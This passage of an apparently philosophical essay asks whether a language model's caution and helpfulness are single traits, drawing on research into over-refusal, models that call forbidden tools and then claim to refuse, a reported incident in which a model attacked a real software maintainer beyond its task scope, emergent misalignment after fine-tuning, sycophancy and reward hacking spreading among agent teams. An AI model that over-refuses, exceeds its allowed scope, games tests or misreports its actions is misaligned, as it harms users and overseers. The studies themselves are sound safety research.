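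Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, extends the account to hopes, loves and other attitudes, and compares them with personality traits such as extraversion. He calls the account "superficial" because it identifies an attitude with a pattern in what people do, feel and think, rather than with whatever produces that pattern. He also denies that there is a principled divide between a broad disposition and a cluster of narrow ones. If he is right, the conjunction view and the unity view describe the same pattern, and neither is more fundamental. Vetter would object that this overlooks cases like charge, where a single law connects the tracks. Schwitzgebel's position is more attractive for honesty, where no law connects them.

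Schwitzgebel also has an answer to Choi's question of what makes two dispositions tracks of the same one. Returning lost money and admitting mistakes both belong to honesty because ordinary people regard both as characteristic of an honest person. This explains how we use the word, but it gives us no reason to expect that a child who does one will also do the other. Stereotypes can be inaccurate, as Schwitzgebel notes with the example of fashion models, who are stereotypically dull but may not be. Hartshorne and May's low correlations suggest that our stereotype of the honest person describes few people closely, and that many of us are neither quite honest nor quite dishonest. Doris would say that these people lack the trait.

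Schwitzgebel thinks his account has the advantage of allowing for such in-between cases. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his account of belief in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The rival "deep" accounts identify a belief with something that causes the pattern, such as a representation stored in the mind. A similar dispute arises over honesty. Suppose that one system in a woman's brain governs what she says, a separate one governs what she does, and both happen to make her honest. Mumford's functionalism identifies a trait with whatever occupies its causal role, so neither system is her honesty, because neither occupies the whole role. On Schwitzgebel's account, she is honest because she fits the profile.

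This possibility is plausible. In *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, Owens quotes the philosopher Stephen Stich's suggestion that a mind might keep "two sets of books", one for speech and the other for the rest of behaviour. People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated can pick out a matching picture with the left hand while denying that they saw anything. Owens takes such cases as a reason to understand mental states as dispositions rather than inner causes, but he objects to Schwitzgebel's separate stereotype for each state. He thinks that when we ascribe beliefs and traits to people, we describe their whole profile of dispositions at once. This view fits the boy who lets his friend copy, since we can understand what he does only by considering his honesty and loyalty together. But if Owens is right, honesty has no list of tracks of its own, so it is hard to say what the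 conjunction theorist's conjunction would contain.

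## Is a language model's caution one trait? (2023–2026)

Hartshorne and May could give each child only a limited number of tests, and no child could take the same test twice as if for the first time, but researchers testing a language model can erase the conversation and start again as often as they like. A language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. A business that uses the model usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many models can also use tools by writing commands that other software carries out, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. A model that works through a task this way is called an agent.

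People call some models more cautious than others, much as they call some people prouder than others. The word "cautious" describes how a model responds and need not imply that the model fears anything.

### Four ways of being cautious

| Track | Sample request | Cautious response |
|---|---|---|
| Declining dangerous requests | "How can I get into my neighbour's email account?" | Declines to explain |
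| Admitting uncertainty | "How many people lived in my grandmother's village in 1911?" | Gives a rough guess, if any, and marks it as a guess |
| Warning of side effects | "Write a script that renames all the photos in this folder." | Supplies the script and warns that it will break the links in the user's album |
| Asking before an irreversible action | "This server is full. Make some room." | Asks before deleting the only copy of a backup |

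These responses have about as little in common as refusing help and brooding over a slight. The aim of avoiding harm would explain three of them, but not the one about the village, where a wrong guess would probably harm nobody. Each track also divides further. Requests can be more or less dangerous, and a model may decline to help with a burglary but not with a slightly dishonest insurance claim. Vetter's argument from amounts therefore applies to declining requests as much as to a vase.

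The tracks can also interfere with one another. A model that declines to touch the server never has a reason to ask before deleting anything, so its rate of careless deletions may be low only because it seldom does what users want.

Most early research dealt with refusals, and it soon became clear that not all of them reflect good judgement. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones. Many of the harmless requests only sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. In 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, which contains about 80,000 harmless requests of this kind, and found that models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too.

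A model that will not discuss killing a Python process may be cautious but mistaken, like a walker who jumps back from a coil of rope because he takes it for a snake. But if the model answers when someone writes "stop" instead of "kill", the word probably triggered the refusal, and we have less reason to connect the refusal with how the model treats backups.

Counting refusals also misses much of what makes an agent safe. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared tasks that an agent could complete safely with tasks that it could not. Where a safe way existed, open-weight models with extra safety training refused more often than other open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about equally often but differed in safety, because safety also depended on what the models did when they did not refuse. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar mismatch when it tested whether four models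 would sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, reports no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research.

### What can vary when there is only one model?

To correlate two tracks, we need many cases that can differ in both. Hartshorne and May tested thousands of children. A researcher with one model has to decide what to use as cases instead, and that decision determines which question the study addresses.

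One way to test whether a model's caution is one trait is to reword the requests. If an urgent tone makes a model both less likely to decline dangerous requests and less likely to ask before deleting files, the two tracks respond to the same features of language. Because this test looks at a single model, it is the closest parallel to checking whether a tired or hurried woman becomes less honest in every way at once.

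Changing the system prompt shows whether the tracks respond together to instructions, but the result is harder to interpret if the prompt mentions more than one track. In an experiment described below, one system prompt included instructions to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool and to explain why the model could not comply with suspicious requests. If both behaviours increase under this prompt, the models may be following two separate instructions.

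Researchers can also compare successive versions of a model. If the versions that decline more often also admit uncertainty more often, then the changes developers make between versions tend to affect both tracks. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that some newer versions behaved unsafely less often than their predecessors, by amounts that varied between model families. But a company may train two behaviours separately for the same release, and most models have had few versions to compare.

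Comparing models from different companies comes closest to what Hartshorne and May did. A buyer can use the comparison to judge whether a model that is careful in one way is likely to be careful in others. However, a company that worries about safety will probably work on all four tracks, so a high correlation may reflect the company's policy rather than any connection between the tracks inside its models.

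These correlations can differ. Suppose one strict company and one lax company each release twenty versions, and within each company the tracks vary independently. If we pool the forty versions, declining and asking will be correlated, because the strict company's versions tend to do more of both. Within either company, the correlation will be about zero.

The test itself can also make a model's answers agree. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes this argument, as its title indicates, against using psychological tests designed for people to describe models. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will look consistently cautious if the cautious option always comes first.

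### Four tracks at 80 per cent

Suppose a company has saved 100 versions of a model, and each of the four tracks holds in 80 of them. We might say that a track holds in a version if the version gives the cautious response at least nine times out of ten. If the tracks are independent, the share of versions in which all four hold together is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096,

or about 41 versions. If the tracks are fully tied, so that a version has either all of them or none, the number is 80.

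If 43 of the 100 versions have all four tracks, the tracks are hardly connected, while 78 would mean they nearly always occur together, and 60 is about halfway between. If the tracks tend to exclude one another, the number can also fall below 41, which is what we would expect if they were independent. Each track is missing from 20 versions, so if no version lacks more than one, 80 versions lack one track and only 20 have all four.

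The comparison is weak evidence when there are few versions. If the tracks are independent, six or more of ten versions will have all four tracks about 18 per cent of the time, whereas 60 or more of 100 versions will have all four less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

The result also depends on how many tracks we require. Schwitzgebel would call a version cautious if it matched the profile well enough. We might count three of the four tracks as enough, ignoring that some may be more central than others. About 82 versions would then qualify if the tracks are independent, and 80 if they are fully tied. These counts are too close to distinguish the two cases, so we can only tell whether the tracks are connected from the number of versions with all four.

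Even a result of 80 would not show that caution is a single property, because a company's policy could make separate tracks occur together, just as strict parents might raise children who neither steal nor lie.

### Refusing in words and in action

Researchers have mostly compared what a model writes with what it does. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models in settings such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They gave each model simulated tools, described in its instructions as giving access to sensitive data, and sent requests meant to make it misuse them. In some runs, a model called a forbidden tool and then refused in its final answer. One wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had already requested the protected records and exported a document. Even with system prompts that stressed safety, this behaviour occurred in 219 runs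 and in all six models.

Part of the explanation may be that the model acts before it declines. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the answer a model gave after it had finished using its tools, and they did not count an answer as a refusal if it revealed any of the private data. In these runs, the model was careful about passing on the data but not about fetching it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports the same order in seven open-weight models, which issued the command and then declined in words. So we might split declining into two tracks, one for disclosing and one for acting.

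*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested each request on a model several times in separate conversations, including one where the model could only reply in words and one where it had tools. The 2,304 prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and half were harmful. The paper used fixed rules to decide whether a command was unsafe, for example because it claimed an approval that nobody had given. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe command when the same model had tools.

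The next table compares these results with the two benchmarks from the example above, using the 384 harmful requests that each model received in both forms. We used the rates that Gupta and colleagues report to calculate the figures for requests that a model handled cautiously in both forms.

| Model | Refused in chat | No unsafe command with tools | Both, if unrelated | Both, observed | Both, if fully tied |
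|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 46% | 34% | 36% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 65% | 28% | 31% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 71% | 54% | 59% | 71% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 89% | 59% | 60% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 83% | 52% | 55% | 63% |

In every model, the two kinds of caution occur together slightly more often than they would by chance, but the observed figure is much closer to the one expected if they were unrelated than if they were fully tied. The link is strongest in Llama, which by the same calculation issued unsafe commands for about 23 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat and about 48 per cent of the others. Because the table compares requests within each model, it shows that a model's refusal of a request in chat weakly predicts how it will handle the same request with tools.

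The comparison between models doesn't support a single trait either. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen issued unsafe commands nearly twice as often. Command R looks the safest with tools, mainly because it rarely uses them. It used a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests, and every time it did, the command was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama, so we might call it inactive rather than cautious.

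Some of the gap may come from wording, because the prompts with tools named particular tools and the chat prompts did not. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison, in which the researchers added tools but left the prompts and rules unchanged. They also found that models said acceptable things while taking actions that broke the rules, though in only one domain.

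System prompts had large effects that varied from model to model. In all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a prompt that stressed safety reduced the share of refused requests that led to unsafe commands, but the drop was from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma and only from 25 to 23 per cent in Mistral. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised the share to 49 per cent in Mistral but slightly lowered it in Gemma and Qwen. Cartagena and Teixeira found that changing the system prompt shifted the rate of safe tool use by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and by 57 in the most affected. Much of what people call a model's caution may therefore be a property of the model together with its instructions.

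### Warning, stopping and overdoing it

Researchers have studied the other tracks less, but their findings also suggest that the tracks are separate. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), agents did everyday work such as organising information across several services. They rejected openly suspicious attacks more reliably than they handled risks hidden in ordinary tasks, so an agent can be good at declining but poor at noticing side effects. Unsafe behaviour often came from doing too much, such as collecting more private information than needed or altering stored files.

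Agents can also warn of a danger without stopping. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested agents with risky add-ons written by third parties. GPT-5.4 warned of the danger and then finished the task safely in 74 per cent of cases, and ran the risky add-on without noticing the danger in 17 per cent. Agents hardly ever warned and then stopped when they ran inside Codex or Gemini CLI, two programs that let a model work on a user's computer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 38 per cent of cases when it ran inside Claude Code, a similar program. *OpenSkillRisk* attributes the ability to stop largely to this surrounding software. If this is right, stopping depends on the software as well as the model, just as the hollow that Heil's ball leaves in clay depends on the clay as well as the ball.

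There is less evidence about whether models admit uncertainty. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared how models described their own personalities with how they behaved in several tasks, including one on "self-reflective honesty". The descriptions rarely predicted behaviour, and Qwen was the only model family in which all the self-described traits matched behaviour on the honesty task. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on 2,300 scenarios and warned that the traits models claim in questionnaires, which often include low impulsiveness, may not carry over to their behaviour. A model's description of itself is therefore not a reliable guide to whether it is cautious.

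None of these studies measured all four tracks in the same models, so nobody can use them to calculate how often all four occur together.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence against a simple version of the idea that caution is one trait because recognising danger lies behind all its tracks. The paper examines a model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for four kinds of request: harmful ones that the model refused, harmless ones that it accepted, harmless ones that it wrongly refused and harmful ones that it wrongly accepted. At one point in the processing, the states were grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of the model's response. At a later point, they were grouped by whether the model would refuse. A model can thus represent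 a request as harmless and still refuse it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal are also nearly unrelated in the internal states of GPT-OSS, a newer model from OpenAI.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found the same separation between judging an action and choosing it. They asked models whether a rule forbade a certain action in a given situation, and separately let them choose what to do in that situation. Three open-weight models sometimes judged correctly that an action should be blocked and still preferred it. Information about the rule was still present in the model when it chose, but the internal changes that most affected the judgement had little effect on the choice.

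The most serious example occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to extract a protected piece of data from an imitation computer network, and left the model connected to the internet. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

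The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the attack or let it continue with a simulated internet.

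After about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every run, even with sixteen statements. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where they described the attack as harmful when questioned. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

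Ryle judged what his skater believed about the ice by what the skater did, not by what he said. By the same reasoning, Mythos 5's answers are weak evidence that it is cautious. A unity theorist could reply that the model is cautious but that pressure to finish the task masks this, as packaging masks the fragility of a glass. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training that favoured completing tasks biased the model's reasoning, though they call their evidence indirect. But we can unpack a glass and break it, whereas a cybersecurity agent nearly always has a task to finish. If the model's caution appears only when no task competes with it, it is hard to distinguish from a local trait of giving careful answers to questions.

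The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly wrote in its reasoning that the attack was harmful or out of scope. When Mythos 5 held back, it had usually met a practical obstacle, such as a test meant to block automated account creation. Both outcomes count as "no attack", but only the first is a plausible manifestation of caution.

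The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks like a change between versions that we could compare with changes in the other tracks. However, the later Anthropic models also raised the possibility that the scenario was a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer versions may have become more cautious or only better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. They also studied only cybersecurity tasks, so their results do not show how the same models would handle a full server or an uncertain fact.

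### What six philosophers would need to find

The philosophers discussed earlier would not all interpret this evidence the same way, because they have different criteria for calling a model's caution one disposition.

| Philosopher | What would make caution one disposition | What researchers have found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Calling the model cautious lets us predict its varied responses in new situations, with some lapses | Predictions from chat to tool use often fail |
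| Mumford | One property of the particular model plays the whole causal role, from each kind of risk to the fitting response | Registering harm and refusing depend on largely separate internal states |
| Lowe | All four responses belong to one fundamental type of manifestation | "Avoiding harm" covers three of them at most, and loosely |
| Bird | One stimulus leads to one manifestation; otherwise caution is at best a conjunction of exact dispositions | The tracks differ in both, and many models lack some of them |
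| Vetter | The model can easily produce one outcome that all four tracks share | Nobody has identified such an outcome |
| Choi | The tracks meet some condition for belonging to one disposition, perhaps a shared causal basis | Researchers have compared the basis of judging with that of refusing, but not the bases of all four tracks |

Ryle's standard is the easiest to meet, since he expected exceptions and did not require a common cause. It would also let us call a model that reliably declines in chat but not with tools "cautious in conversation", a description that still supports inferences, though about fewer situations.

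Bird's view allows a model to have some tracks of caution without others, because he never expected a trait of this kind to be one basic property. But if caution is a conjunction of these tracks, a model that lacks one of them is not cautious, so hardly any of the models above would count as cautious.

Caution is awkward for Vetter for the same reason hardness is. We often call a model cautious because people cannot easily get it to do damage, and this is an inability rather than an outcome. She could define caution by the ability to hold back, but a model that supplies a script with a warning attached is not obviously holding back.

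Mumford and Choi would benefit most from the subject being a machine, because every number a language model computes can be recorded. Researchers could look for an internal state that changes whenever a model declines, warns, admits uncertainty or asks a question, and then test whether altering that state changes all four behaviors. Even if they found one, it might be like the free electrons in copper, which underlie both electrical and thermal conductivity, though we still count these as separate dispositions.

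## Helpfulness, and what training one behaviour does to others (2025–2026)

A man asks a chat assistant to write to his former landlord, who still has his deposit. A helpful model writes the letter. It may also read his attached lease rather than write a standard letter, point out that his right to claim expires next week, and tell him that the lease gives the landlord thirty days to pay, not the fourteen he remembers. These are four tracks of helpfulness: answering, making an effort, volunteering information the user needs, and correcting the user's mistakes. A model may have some of them without the others. For example, it might write a fluent letter that demands payment within fourteen days, which would not help the man much.

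A person may give a higher rating to a model that agrees with them, so training on people's ratings can strengthen one track while it weakens another. Researchers call agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth "sycophancy".

### Changing one behaviour on purpose

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually requests paired with answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its responses, to make answers like those in the examples more likely. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them.

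Comparing released versions of a model left it unclear whether two tracks were connected inside it. Fine-tuning allows a test that Hartshorne and May could not run, because they could not copy children. Researchers can train one copy of a model on bad advice about cars and another on good advice, then ask both about something else, such as loneliness. If the answers differ, nobody trained that difference directly.

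Some outcomes are more informative than others. If training makes a model correct fewer mistakes but volunteer as much as before, one track can change without the other, at least in that model. If both decline, training has altered something on which both depend, but this need not be a single trait, just as copper's electrical and thermal conductivities are not a single disposition. Both can also decline because training has damaged the model's abilities in general.

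### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. Giving users code that exposes them to attack is a failure of helpfulness, but the training also changed the model's behaviour outside coding. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

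In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, then tested them on 44 questions that might bring out malicious or unethical replies. When a user asked a copy trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct advice did not behave like this.

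To test whether the model was picking up traces of a malicious author from the wrong answers, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers again produced misaligned replies to other questions, so the effect does not depend on copying someone else's text.

Soligo and colleagues studied why the damage is so hard to contain. As Hao and Andrews (2026) summarise the result in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a generally misaligned model fits the narrow training examples better than one that misbehaves only on their subject, and general misbehaviour is also a more efficient and stable outcome of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by varying the size of the training steps over time while a model learned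 to give risky financial advice. None of their schedules made the model behave markedly better elsewhere while learning the bad advice equally well.

A model that gives careless answers about money but careful ones about everything else has to learn where the carelessness stops, which helps explain these results. This does not show that carelessness about money and carelessness about health were a single disposition before training. It may only have been easy to change both at once in the network.

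The effect also does not extend to every behaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks that could be passed by exploiting flaws in the grading, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one open-weight model on risky financial advice. It then gave harmful replies to harmless questions, but stayed about as cautious as before with openly harmful requests.

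Rao and colleagues also found that surface features of the data can mislead researchers. Training on 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and further bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had reported full recovery after 200 harmless examples. Their data were different, but quick recovery is weak evidence that a single underlying property has switched back.

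### Similar totals, different profiles

Most of these studies measured misalignment as the share of answers that a grader judged misaligned, so a model that lies and a model that insults people could have the same rate. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of bad examples and compared each of the resulting 104 models with its original on up to 3,202 test items. Following Hao and Andrews, they counted a change as emergent only if it lay outside the subject of the training, so bad medical advice from a model trained to give it would not count.

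They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If a model deceives users in 20 per cent of its answers before training and 60 per cent afterwards, the shift is

(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5.

The next table gives shifts for four of the models, averaged over the training sets. The last column averages all eight behaviours, including four not shown.

| Model | False statements of fact | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content | All eight behaviours |
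|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B have almost the same average, but training made Qwen noticeably more sycophantic and left Gemma's sycophancy unchanged. In Gemma-4-31B, hardly anything except deception rose. The deception figures need some care because the models already scored between 46 and 70 per cent before training, which left so little room to rise that a modest increase counts as a large shift.

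The proportions depended on the training data as well as the model. A single underlying property that influenced each behaviour to a different degree in each model would not explain this, because the proportions should then depend only on the model. Averaged over the eight models, deception rose most after nine of the thirteen training sets, and some other behaviour rose most after the remaining four. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that matched on the usual single rate, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

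The single rate still had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so bad behaviours tend to rise together, though not in fixed proportions. Some of this joint rise may reflect lost competence, since Ministral, the most affected model, also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set, so they could not measure how much the profiles vary by chance.

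### Warmth, praise and agreement

Training a model to give bad advice is an extreme change. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025) tests something closer to what a developer might do to make a helpful model more pleasant. The instructions for preparing the training answers asked for empathy, reassurance, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, but also for every factual detail to stay the same. The trained models nevertheless became less reliable and more sycophantic. In the deposit example, such a model might sympathise with the man about his landlord and leave his mistake about the fourteen days uncorrected.

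Here, training one track of helpfulness affects another, and the explanation may be simple. A model that learns to validate feelings may also learn to validate whatever the user has just asserted, because users often express feelings and make assertions in the same sentence. This raises the question of whether a more precise method could change these behaviours separately.

One such method is steering, in which researchers change a model's internal state while it produces an answer, without altering its weights. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, uses steering. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers started with a plain-language description of a trait. They then averaged the model's internal states over answers that displayed the trait, and subtracted the average over answers that did not. The difference is the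 persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the internal state strengthens the trait, and subtracting a multiple suppresses it.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate vectors of this kind for three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that can answer correctly but says 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If it says "You are brilliant" before answering, it shows sycophantic praise, whatever answer follows. If the user instead says 6 and the model agrees, it shows genuine agreement.

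Adding the vector for sycophantic agreement to Qwen3-30B raised that behaviour by 17 percentage points, averaged over the network's layers, while praise and genuine agreement each moved by no more than about 1 point on average. The vectors for praise and genuine agreement were similarly selective. The vectors were less selective in a smaller Llama model, where the praise vector changed praise by 39 points and the most affected other behaviour by 8. On harder questions about common misconceptions, the researchers could still change the behaviours separately, though less sharply.

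So a model's readiness to correct a mistake can change while its flattery stays the same. This does not contradict the experiment on warmth. Steering shows that two behaviours can change separately with a tool built for that purpose, while fine-tuning shows what tends to happen without one. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied only three behaviours and tested praise mainly on artificial examples, so their result does not show how other forms of deference are related.

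They also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as though it were one thing. A vector built from a mixture of flattering and agreeing answers overlaps with the vector for each, so adding it increases both. Other persona vectors may also be mixtures. If a single vector makes a model more helpful in every respect, helpfulness may be one property, or the vector may combine the vectors for several.

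To show that two abilities are distinct, psychologists look for a double dissociation. For example, one stroke patient may understand speech but struggle to produce it, while another speaks fluently but understands little. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) applied this idea to two ways a model may give in when a user pushes back, either by abandoning a correct fact or by giving up a neutral position and adopting the user's opinion.

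The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal state, when it had given in to the user about a fact, then tested it on opinions. A score of 1 means perfect recognition and 0.5 is chance. In Gemma-3-12B, the score fell only from 0.98 on facts to 0.91 on opinions, but in Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 0.91 to 0.61. Each behaviour's steering vector also worked well on the other behaviour in Gemma, but much less well in Llama. The researchers could not rule out every incidental difference between their two sets of conversations. If they are right, though, giving in to users is close to a single disposition in Gemma and two dispositions in Llama, and analysing the word "sycophantic" could not have revealed this.

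### Rewarding good behaviour

Spread can also make models better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained two OpenAI models identically except for 5 per cent of the training. In that 5 per cent, one model was given conversations about health and rewarded for beneficial behaviour, such as honesty and care about risk. It outscored the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of these improvements were statistically significant. On a test of avoiding cheating in programming, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

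This may be weaker evidence of a common cause than it looks, because the training covered a narrower range of subjects than of behaviours. The reward covered beneficial conduct in general, so much of the spread may be within the same trait, such as from honesty about medicines to honesty about code. That is weaker evidence that honesty brings other good traits with it.

In another experiment, using a version of the training that covered many subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests of alignment and health advice, whereas rewarding beneficial behaviour improved seven of them. Being more willing to do what users ask therefore did not make the model more honest or careful. The comparison model had presumably already received plenty of training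 in ordinary helpfulness, so a little more may have had little effect.

The beneficial training also made the model worse at the first track of helpfulness, answering, as refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. When the researchers compared only the questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals do not account for the other gains.

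Across a range of released OpenAI models, by contrast, the average correlation between scores on different alignment tests was only 0.107. If a common influence exists, the many other differences between releases may hide it. The low average would fit a shared trait that affects every test a little, as in the model of honesty that gave the children low correlations. It would also fit a reward that itself covered many traits, which then improved side by side.

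### A cheat that carries over

A behaviour can also spread without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7 per cent of cases when they worked alone. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

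Vaid then gave agents a second problem with nothing from teammates to look at. In the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated on the second problem if the first had included an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if it had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the difference was much smaller, at 39 against 32 per cent.

The weights did not change in any of these experiments, so the model had the same dispositions throughout. The conversations differed in whether they contained a successful cheat, which made them different stimuli. The result is closer to a man who stays irritable all evening after a quarrel than to one who has become an irritable person. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and nobody checked whether the agents that cheated also made less effort or concealed more in other kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show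 the effect, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

### Why the tracks move together

One explanation of the spread is that training on financial questions may change a model's answers to other questions to the extent that it already processes the two alike, even if people see no resemblance. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal states for training requests and test questions. Where these states overlapped more before fine-tuning, fine-tuning tended to shift them in more similar directions. The states for the test questions before fine-tuning also predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well the model behaved on them afterwards. Similarity explains why the spread is uneven, which a single property would not, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained.

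Another explanation is that the model has learned a character. Under the persona selection model, a hypothesis that Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in 2026, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its initial training text, and later training selects and refines one of them. Training on bad advice about cars would then favour a character who gives bad advice in general, such as recommending bank robbery. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. One component of GPT-4o's internal state, which they labelled a "toxic persona", was active in all the emergently misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

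Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested the idea with good behaviour. They took a small model that had learned to be helpful but not to refuse, and trained it to respond well to only one kind of harmful request, such as help with harassment. A second model had revised the example answers to fit one of four ethical outlooks, including consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and Kantian ethics, which relies on rules. The trained models also handled other kinds of harmful request better and tended to endorse statements typical of the outlook behind their examples, though how far the training spread depended on the outlook. The revised answers may have expressed that outlook openly, so the models may have learned it from the wording rather than inferred it from a pattern of refusals.

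Even if the character explanation is right, a character combines several traits. A villain in a novel may be cruel, deceitful and vain, and a model that starts to imitate him will acquire all three traits together. Selecting that character would cause all three, but they would remain as distinct as they are in the novel.

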